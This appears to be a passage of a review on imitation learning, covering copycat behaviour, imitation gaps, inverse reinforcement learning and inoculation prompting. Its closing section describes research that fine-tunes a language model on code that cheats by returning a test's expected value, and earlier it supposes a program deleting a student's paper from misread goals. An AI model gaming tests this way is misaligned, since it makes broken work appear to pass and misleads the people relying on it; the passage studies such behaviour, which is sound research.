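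Removing everything about the previous action would discard useful information, because the right action is usually similar to the last one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action. If the current action is "brake", the adversary can already predict that the previous one was probably "brake", so the encoder gains nothing by removing what the two have in common. Training removes only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't supply. Wen and colleagues also add noise to the features and penalise the encoder for passing on more information than it needs.

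The table shows average rewards when the policies could observe the positions of a robot's joints but not their speeds. The experts were trained programs that had full information.

| Simulated robot | Cloning, latest observation | Cloning, two observations | With adversary and noise | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
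| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The method needs only recordings. An older method, *DAgger*, did better on all six tasks, but it requires an expert who can answer queries. DAgger lets the learner act, collects the expert's choice of action in the resulting situations, and adds those choices to the training data. It used 1,000 queries on most of these tasks and 500,000 on Humanoid.

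The adversary was less useful with camera images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a simulated car trained with the adversary completed an average of 31.2 test drives in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for one trained by ordinary cloning from several images.

Chuang and colleagues instead train one network to predict how the expert's action changes from one moment to the next. Repeating the last action doesn't help with this, because it amounts to predicting no change. A second network chooses the action from the latest image and the first network's features. A car driven this way completed 52.0 drives.

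They also tested directly for copycat behaviour by replacing every past image with a copy of the latest one, which made a moving car appear to be standing still. Ordinary cloning wrongly stopped the car in 40.9% of cases, and their method did so in 16.2%.

### When history helps and when it misleads

More recent policies can have the opposite fault of making too little use of past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that this often happens with diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random noise. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled the performance of policies given long histories. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found it unclear whether this extra task helps by itself.

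How much the extra task helps seems to depend on whether past actions reveal what the robot has achieved. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on physical robots. It helped with swapping mugs, where the robot's past movements show which mug it has already moved, but not with searching drawers for a key, where the robot pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or its grip slipped.

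Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a lack of varied histories. Demonstrators rarely fail, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after, say, two missed grasps. To test whether better features could make up for this, they trained a simulated robot's image encoder to predict how many buttons of a password the robot had pressed, the information the policy needed to remember. The count became more accurate on held-out recordings, but much less accurate when the robot acted for itself. The robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

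One paper proposes giving the policy the latest image and a few *keyframes*, such as the moment when a drawer opened. A vision-language model picks these out using a description of the events that matter. Across four physical tasks, the robot succeeded 53.6% of the time with keyframes, 31.8% with past-action prediction and 12.8% with an ordinary history. On a task involving a mug, ordinary history did as well as keyframes once the policy had enough demonstrations, so more data can sometimes make up for the lack of keyframes.

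### Same past, different destination

Ordinary test recordings can hide copycat behaviour in driving planners, because a car's next few seconds usually follow from its last few. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test called Causality9k from real traffic recordings. They kept the first second of each recording and added new destinations that require the car to turn, change lanes or go straight on, which expanded 3,888 scenes to about 9,100. A planner that merely continues the car's past movement will miss many of the new destinations.

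| Planner | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation only | Original and new | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Original and new | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

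*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error, using rewards. Here it made the car much more likely to arrive, but also more likely to crash or leave the road.

The fall from 51.0% to 30.8% may overstate the copycat problem. The imitation planner proposes six paths without receiving the destination, and in the harder test Zhou and colleagues picked the path that ended nearest to it. The combined planner received the destination as an input, so part of its advantage may come from that input rather than from the trials.

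### When copying an input is the exact solution

More data doesn't always remove a shortcut. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over. The module learns to output the correction Δ = a_h − a_b, where a_h is the operator's action and a_b is the model's. The robot adds this correction to the model's actions in its next attempts.

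It seems natural to show the module the action that it has to correct. But the module's error can be rewritten as

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs a_b + Δ and tries to copy the operator directly. If the module receives a_b as an input, it can turn any such policy into a correction by subtracting a_b from its output. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch.

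For example, suppose the large model moves the gripper 5 mm to the right and the operator moves it 2 mm to the left, so the correction is −7 mm. The module can get −5 by reversing the sign of its input, the model's action, but it must work out the −2 from the camera images. When the robot adds the correction, the 5 and the −5 cancel, and nothing remains of the large model's skill. More data could only make the module a better clone of the operator, because cancelling the model's action is part of the exact solution.

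To fix this, Guo and colleagues withhold the large model's action from the module and give it only the action's size. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95.0% with the module, and 40.0% when the module also received the model's action. The proof doesn't fully explain why withholding the action works. The module receives the same images as the large model, so a big enough module could still reconstruct the action and cancel it. Presumably a small module trained on a few corrections can't learn to do this.

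The training data also leave out one of the operator's habits. People move the robot slowly when they take over, so the data keep the operator's path but use the large model's step size. Without this change, the success rate was 77.5%.

### Experts who see more than the learner

The learner can also have too few cues instead of too many, because the expert may respond to something the learner can't observe, as when the doctor scans patients because they are coughing blood. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *imitation gap* for the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's.

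The main example has four doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the other two give −2. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so its best policy is to learn the code and open the first door every time.

A learner that imitates the expert sees each unlocked door chosen a third of the time, for no visible reason. The best match to these demonstrations is to pick an unlocked door at random, which earns on average

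$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$$

With N doors, the average reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −1.56 for ten doors. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because always opening the same unlocked door has the same average reward. Although the expert is perfect, imitating it is worse than opening no door at all. The demonstrations never include the code, because an expert who knows which door is good doesn't need it.

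Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect imitation always averages the expert's policies in this way across situations that look the same to the learner.

A well-informed expert also never demonstrates how to look for information it already has. If a robot must reach a goal at one end of a corridor but can see only a few steps ahead, it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. An expert who knows where the goal is walks straight to it, so a robot trained to copy the expert moves left or right at random until it can see an end. In a two-dimensional version of this task, learners did better with teachers who could see about as far as the learners could than with better-informed teachers.

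*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a model that answers questions about images. The model's teacher is given an enlarged crop of the important part of the image. Copying the teacher's answers can teach the model what to answer once it has the right view, but not when or where to zoom in.

As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues propose ADVISOR, which imitates the expert only where imitation is possible. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation and measures how far that policy remains from the expert in each situation. If this distance is d, imitation gets a weight of e^(−αd), where α is a positive number, or zero if d exceeds a set limit. Reinforcement learning gets the rest of the weight.

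With four doors, the extra policy gives the expert's door a probability of 1/3, so d is log 3, or about 1.1. If α is 4, imitation has a weight of at most 1/81, so the learner can find the code through trial and error. Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR beat imitation, reinforcement learning and several combinations of the two on ten simulated tasks. However, ADVISOR needs trials with rewards and an expert that supplies the right action during them.

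One can also estimate how much of an expert's behaviour a learner could reproduce. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) groups situations that look alike to the learner and checks how often the teacher's actions agree within each group. For the doctor who scans the one patient in ten who is coughing blood, the most accurate prediction from the records is "no scan", so a learner using only the records can match the doctor at most 90% of the time. The teacher in that paper is a program. A human expert's random errors and free choices would also lower the estimate, so a low figure wouldn't prove that the expert had hidden information.

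### Teachers that are easier to imitate

Sometimes researchers can change the teacher instead of the learner. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated car that learns from a scripted driver with exact knowledge of the surrounding traffic. They rewrote the script so that the driver ignored anything outside the learner's camera view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked near visible hazards without relying on exact speeds.

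With the same network and amount of data, the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a test with short routes. The scripted driver's own score stayed the same, so this is good evidence that an expert can become a better teacher without becoming better at the task.

Yanze Zhang, Hao Liu and colleagues used the same idea in a robotics competition (*Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, 2026). Their teacher was also a script, with access to the exact positions of objects in a simulator. They call a teacher *imitable* if it acts the same way in situations that look the same to the learner and its technique leaves enough room for the learner's small errors.

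The script that Yanze Zhang and colleagues used as the expert originally held still sometimes for up to 25 steps while the arm settled. The learner had no memory, so after stopping in such a position it saw the same image, predicted "hold" again and never moved. One version failed all 240 attempts at inserting a letter-shaped peg, usually because it kept holding a peg that was already in place. The team then limited the script's pauses to three steps.

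Another habit caused causal confusion. The script always began pushing a switch from 4 cm away, so "push to the switch" and "move 4 cm" fitted the demonstrations equally well. The learner learned the second, and missed when it started from a different distance. The starting distance was a free choice, but it looked like part of the skill because the script never varied it. The team then varied it between 2.5 and 7 cm, which made the learner use the image to judge how far to push.

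For the peg task, the team also made the script demonstrate off-centre grasps and how to recover from them, and had it take over when the learner got into trouble. The official score rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same network and 32% more data. It reached 0.88 after further changes and nearly twice as much data again. The team made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. All the tests were in simulation, and a human expert's behaviour is harder to change than a script. A person could vary a starting position when asked, but might find it much harder to ignore something they can see.

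Other researchers try to automate the redesign. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) train the teacher to act only on information that the learner can recover from its own observations. This requires the teacher to be a trainable program.

### What each remedy requires

Recordings alone generally can't show which cues influenced the expert, because policies that use different cues can fit the recordings equally well. Methods that use no other data rely on prior knowledge. For example, Wen and colleagues use the knowledge that the expert's previous action is likely to mislead the imitator.

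| Remedy | Tested by | Needs besides ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding excess information about the last action | Wen and colleagues | Nothing |
| Predicting the change in action | Chuang and colleagues | Nothing |
| Predicting past actions | Torne and colleagues | Nothing |
| Keyframes | Mark and colleagues | A description of important events and a model to detect them |
| Testing possible causes | de Haan and colleagues | Scored trials or an expert who answers queries |
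| Combining imitation with reinforcement learning | Zhou and colleagues | Trials with rewards |
| ADVISOR | Weihs and colleagues | Trials with rewards and an expert available during them |
| Corrections that don't use the model's action | Guo and colleagues | An operator who takes over during use |
| Redesigned teachers | Nguyen and colleagues, Yanze Zhang and colleagues | New demonstrations from a teacher that developers can change |

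Another option is to record more than the expert's actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during a demonstration to guide the learner towards the same parts of the image. Gaze data doesn't capture everything that influenced a decision, but it provides evidence about the expert's reasons that the actions alone don't.

Trying out rival policies on hospital patients would be dangerous, but a researcher could show doctors the same case with and without the kidney check and ask whether they would order a scan. Their answers would help separate the cues that influence doctors from those that only accompany their decisions, but would not show whether the doctors are right to respond to those cues.

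## Inferring the expert's goal from imperfect behaviour

A doctor who scans a patient for clots has a goal, and a program given that goal might achieve it more reliably than the doctor does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the goal from behaviour. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for actions that earn a high reward, inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's actions. A program can then plan its own actions to earn as much of that reward as possible, without repeating the demonstrator's slips.

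Inferring the expert's goal is more ambitious than Joshi and colleagues' method of learning which answers are correct, which is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert. A reward function can also carry over to new environments, and it is usually much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

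The proposal depends on distinguishing an expert's mistakes from their wishes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this makes the model of the expert's mistakes the main part of the method. Even a perfectly accurate model of the expert's behaviour only lets a program imitate the expert. To do better than the expert, the program needs a model of the expert's mistakes.

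### Assuming that costly mistakes are rare

To get from actions to goals, a program needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how people's goals produce their actions. If the model is that people always take the best action, a single slip contradicts it. Many methods therefore assume *noisy rationality* (or Boltzmann rationality), in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

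$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s. The number α controls how reliable the demonstrator is. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

In this model, worse mistakes are rarer, whereas ILEED treats mistakes as random guesses. With α = 1 and two options, a doctor picks the better one 88% of the time if it is worth 2 points more, and 55% of the time if it is worth 0.2 points more.

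This assumption handles random error well. If the doctor scans 80 of 100 patients with a history of clots, the odds of a scan are 4 to 1. With α = 1, the program infers that scanning these patients is worth about 1.39 points (log 4) more than not scanning them. It then scans all 100, which corrects the doctor's 20 omissions.

### When a bias looks like a preference

The same doctor also scans 80 of 100 patients with a harmless chest complaint, out of habit. Suppose the program assumes that the doctor gains v points for each clot found and loses c points for each scan. If scans would find clots in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the two scan rates require

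$$0.20\,v - c = 1.39 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01\,v - c = 1.39$$

The only solution is v = 0 and c = −1.39. These values describe a doctor who doesn't care about finding clots and enjoys ordering scans. A program that pursued this goal would scan everybody, so it would follow the habit more strictly than the doctor does.

A false belief can cause the same trouble. Emergency doctors scan patients with a history of prostate cancer about as often as other patients, although their scans are over 50% more likely to find a clot. If a program assumes that the doctors know this, it must infer that they value finding a clot in a prostate cancer patient at most two thirds as much as in anyone else. More likely, they underestimate the risk. Adding data from more doctors wouldn't correct the error, because the doctors share the same bias.

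Giving the reward function more freedom doesn't help either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program can always fit the behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. But this reward mixes what people want with what they expect to happen next. Suppose doctors skip the blood test because the laboratory takes hours. The fitted reward would favour skipping the test, and a program using it would keep skipping the test even after the laboratory became faster.

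### Inferring goals, beliefs and temptations together

One remedy is to put the biases into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes noisy rationality might predict the smoking well but get the person's wishes wrong.

Evans and colleagues allow for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

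In the main example, Alice is walking to lunch. She heads towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, and she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a doughnut. If she had simply wanted to eat at the café, she would have kept walking.

Temptation explains both parts of the walk. Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 points on arrival and takes away 8 a step later, while the café gives her 4 on arrival and 4 a step later. In total, the café is worth 8 points and the doughnut 2. Suppose also that the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop and that k is 1.

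| Steps to the doughnut shop | Discounted value of the doughnut | Discounted value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.80 |

Alice prefers the café until she is one step from the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues call a walker like her *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

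The program considers many possible walkers, each with particular tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise. It weights each one by how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how probable it makes the observed walks:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

In one test, a walker chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on one, reaching the café by a longer route that avoids temptation. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which does account for it, gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café.

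They also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this isn't a clear majority, but it shows that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

The same walk can have several good explanations. Someone who takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The program allows for both explanations, and people who wrote their own explanations also offered both.

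These tests measure agreement with ordinary people's judgments, which could themselves be wrong, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority. The program can also find only the kinds of bias that its designers included. Even with a correct model of discounting, several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains.

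### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a program could learn without prior information about a person's biases. They describe the person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose one doctor orders more scans than most. The doctor may care a great deal about never missing a clot, or may have ordinary priorities and a habit of ordering defensive scans. Either combination of priorities and habits, along with several stranger ones, can lead to exactly the same scans.

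| What the doctor wants | How the doctor acts on it | What a program with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Above all, not to miss a clot | Plans well | Scan about as much as the doctor |
| An ordinary balance of benefits and costs | Plans well but adds defensive scans | Scan less |
| Nothing | Gives a fixed response to each situation | Anything at all |
| To do whatever this doctor does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the doctor exactly |
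| Not to do whatever this doctor does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always do something else |
| The reverse of the ordinary balance | Pursues the opposite of the goal and adds defensive scans | Give the worst care it can |

Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever the program does, its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

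Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest one for any pair that explains it. The third, fourth and fifth pairs in the table are called *degenerate*, and each of them needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. Therefore

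$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + \text{a little} \;\le\; K(\text{true pair}) + \text{a little more}$$

The last pair in the table is the second pair with both parts reversed, so it needs only a few more instructions. Choosing the simpler pair is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish a doctor's goal from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true pair could be a single character. It also does not show that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They argue that the true pair must specify exactly how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree with one another, and even with themselves, about what is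 rational.

One objection is that a similar argument would apply to physics. A theory could start from an empty universe and have "laws" that list everything that happens, yet scientists still find simplicity useful. Perhaps the shortest program that produces a doctor's behaviour does contain the doctor's real goals and a planner. If so, a degenerate pair built from that program would be slightly longer than the true pair. The objection weakens the conjecture but not the proved results, and a program inferring the doctor's goals would still have to pick the true pair over rivals of nearly the same length.

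Observing the doctor for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the program has complete information about what the doctor would do in every possible situation. With that information, the program could predict the doctor perfectly, but it would have no reason to depart from the doctor's behaviour in one way instead of another.

### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's goals are unknowable. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

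A modest assumption is that doctors are better at achieving their goals than at frustrating them. This rules out the possibility that a doctor wants to give the worst possible care. Dawid and Skene's method needs a similar assumption, that annotators do better than chance. But to tell a cautious doctor from a defensive one, a program would also need some idea of how much caution is reasonable.

Noisy rationality is a normative assumption that may be good enough for a narrow task. Christiano thinks a simple model of errors can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that real human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

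A richer assumption is *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of their limited time and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours it because it allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. A program might then learn more about a doctor's priorities from a scan ordered after a careful review than from one ordered in a rush. Armstrong and Mindermann consider resource rationality extremely difficult to put into practice.

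An expert's reasoning can also help reveal their goal. Suppose Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Both explanations fit the call, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is right. Similarly, a doctor's spoken reasoning might mention the risk of a clot or the risk of a complaint. Someone would still have to decide whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

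Changing an expert's situation can also separate explanations of their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests experiments that show how people's behaviour changes in different environments. If a doctor ordered far fewer scans when nobody could sue, fear of lawsuits would be a likely cause of the extra scans. But avoiding lawsuits may be one of the doctor's real goals. If a hospital doesn't want a program to pursue that goal, it has to specify this, because the experiment can't show which of the doctor's goals the program should adopt.

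Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that such interventions can reveal some biases but not others. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two treatments that work 60% and 40% of the time, and mistakes half of the failures for successes. The treatments will seem to work 80% and 70% of the time. This person will behave exactly like an accurate observer who has the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, but whose treatments really do work 80% and 70% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell these two people apart, however many choices they see.

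Confirmation bias is different because it gets stronger as a person becomes more confident. Suppose a person already trusts an option, and the experimenter makes it fail many times in a row. An accurate person will eventually abandon it, while a person with a strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures this test needs for a given error rate. The test can still miss a fixed bias, because a person who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will react to the failures as an accurate person would. An experimenter could arrange such failures in simulated cases, but doing so with real patients would be unacceptable.

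### Learning the bias from data

Choosing by hand which bias to assume can lead a program to badly misread a person's goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

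They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then added one of two others:

- The program knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the goals in the rest.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The program first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

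The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. The tasks were small grid worlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. All 12 demonstrators were simulated. Six had no noise. One of these was optimal, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, respectively. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six.

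The researchers then planned optimally for each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. The table gives the average and some individual results.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy rationality | Learn planner, some goals known | Learn planner, start from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
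| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 points higher on average than the better fixed assumption. Much of that gain came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy. Assuming optimality for the six demonstrators without noise and noisy rationality for the six with it would have given an average of 85.7%. Learning the other biases therefore added about 4 points when some goals were known, and less than 1 point when none were.

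The neural network was also an imperfect planner, and its planning errors lost more reward than its learning gained. For an optimal demonstrator, inference with an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known goals. The exact algorithm assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator, yet it also earned 96% or more for four of the five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy. It did poorly with some of the noisy ones, earning only 8.7% for the demonstrator that was noisy but unbiased.

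One version didn't start from an optimal planner. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward, but it was better than the other versions at predicting what an optimal demonstrator would do in new grid worlds (72.4% of actions, against 62.0% and 63.6% for the two learning methods in the table). This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, where a program predicts someone's actions well but infers their goals almost completely wrongly.

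Shah, Gundotra and colleagues acknowledge that simulated demonstrators in simple worlds are only a starting point. They also call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. For example, a doctor might be overconfident about scans but not about drugs.

### Doing at least as well on every cost

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Rushit Shah, Nikolaos Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of how the expert balances competing aims. It starts from the economist Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, that people facing a hard decision settle for a result they find acceptable. A beginner landing a simulated spacecraft, for example, may be content not to crash, even if the landing was slow and jerky.

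Their method requires a list of quantities to minimize, such as distance from the landing pad and tilt. If the program does at least as well as the demonstrator on every quantity, its result is at least as good however the demonstrator weighs them, so the program doesn't need to infer the weights. As with Dawes's equal-weight formulas, someone needs to know only which quantities matter and whether higher or lower is better for each.

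For a program's attempt ξ and a demonstration ξ̃, the *subdominance* measures how far the program is from beating the demonstration on every cost by a margin:

$$\text{subdom}(\xi,\tilde\xi) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\big)$$

Here f_k is the kth cost, and 1/α_k is its margin. Suppose both margins are 1. A demonstrator lands 4 metres from the pad with a tilt of 2 degrees, and the program lands 2 metres away with a tilt of 2.5 degrees. Distance contributes nothing, because the program landed closer by more than the margin. Tilt contributes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The program uses reinforcement learning to reduce the total over all the demonstrations. A poor demonstration soon stops contributing, so training concentrates on the best ones without anyone labelling them.

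This only partly helps with the doctor who orders extra scans. Suppose that, per thousand patients, the doctor misses 4 clots and orders 100 scans. A program that misses 3 and orders 90 is better whether the doctor is cautious or defensive. A program that misses 5 and orders 50 is better only if one more missed clot matters less than 50 fewer scans, so the original question remains.

The experiments used five simulated tasks, mostly with demonstrations from a partly trained program. On the lunar landing task, the demonstrations averaged 113 points, behavioural cloning scored 164, and the best versions of the new method scored 268. The researchers also measured how often each method matched or beat a demonstration on every cost. The new method was more dependable than any single rival, but a rival had the highest rate on three of the five tasks.

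Another test used lunar landings that non-experts flew with a game controller. These landings averaged 173 points. One version of the method reached 193, while all five competing methods had negative scores. But the other four versions scored between −487 and 6, so success with human data depended heavily on which version was used. The version that reached 193 also needs many practice runs, which are easy to do in a simulator but not in a hospital. A version that learns from the recorded landings alone scored −25.

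### Goals behind written answers

Researchers have begun to infer rewards from the demonstrations used to train language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that this is attractive because many tasks have no answer that a program can check, and collecting people's preferences between answers is costly and noisy.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues for learning a reward function and a policy together, partly because the errors of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of a task's length. Foster and colleagues' better guarantee for training on log-probabilities weakens that argument. The review also argues that a model with an inferred reward can depart from the demonstrations while still serving the expert's intent. This is the original promise of inverse reinforcement learning, and it holds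 only if the inferred reward leaves out the expert's habits.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the objective of supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extract this reward and use it to train the model further, which makes it follow instructions better than the original fine-tuned model. But the reward explains the demonstrations, so an annotator's standard courtesy should earn reward just as useful content does. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to worked reasoning, inferring a reward for the steps instead of training the model to repeat them.

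A more restricted reward gives developers some control over what the model learns. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each answer by a small set of features and train a simple classifier to tell the experts' answers from the model's own using only those features. The classifier supplies the reward. Training on this reward improved models whether or not they had been through supervised fine-tuning. Habits that the features don't measure can't affect the reward. But if answer length were a feature and the experts tended to ramble, the model would be rewarded for rambling too.

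## Keeping a known habit out during fine-tuning

Sometimes a developer knows which habit to keep out of a model, such as annotators praising the question at the start of every answer, or all the doctors at a hospital skipping the blood test. If nearly every example contains the habit, discarding those examples would also discard the skill. *Inoculation prompting*, which two research groups developed separately in 2025, keeps the examples but changes their prompts.

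For annotators who praise every question, it works like this:

1. The developer writes an instruction that requests the habit, such as "Begin by praising the question."
2. The developer adds it to the prompt of every training example and leaves the answers as they are.
3. The model goes through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

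If this works, the model praises questions only when asked to, but still uses everything else it learned all the time. Unlike a majority vote, this method can work on a habit that every annotator shares, because the developer names the habit.

### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed both traits when tested on general chat requests. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. With "You always capitalize your responses" instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The two traits always appeared together in the training data, so the different results came from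 the instruction.

In a second test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French, and the reverse worked too. This version requires knowing which examples contain the habit.

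The instruction about Spanish also kept GPT-4.1 from learning some of the capitals it was supposed to learn, and Tan and colleagues couldn't explain why. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, didn't have this problem.

### Code that passes only the given test

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a Qwen model on Python problems that each came with one test case. Every solution in the training data was a cheat that returned the test's expected value, so it failed on other inputs. One of the added instructions was that the model's code "should only work on the provided test case".

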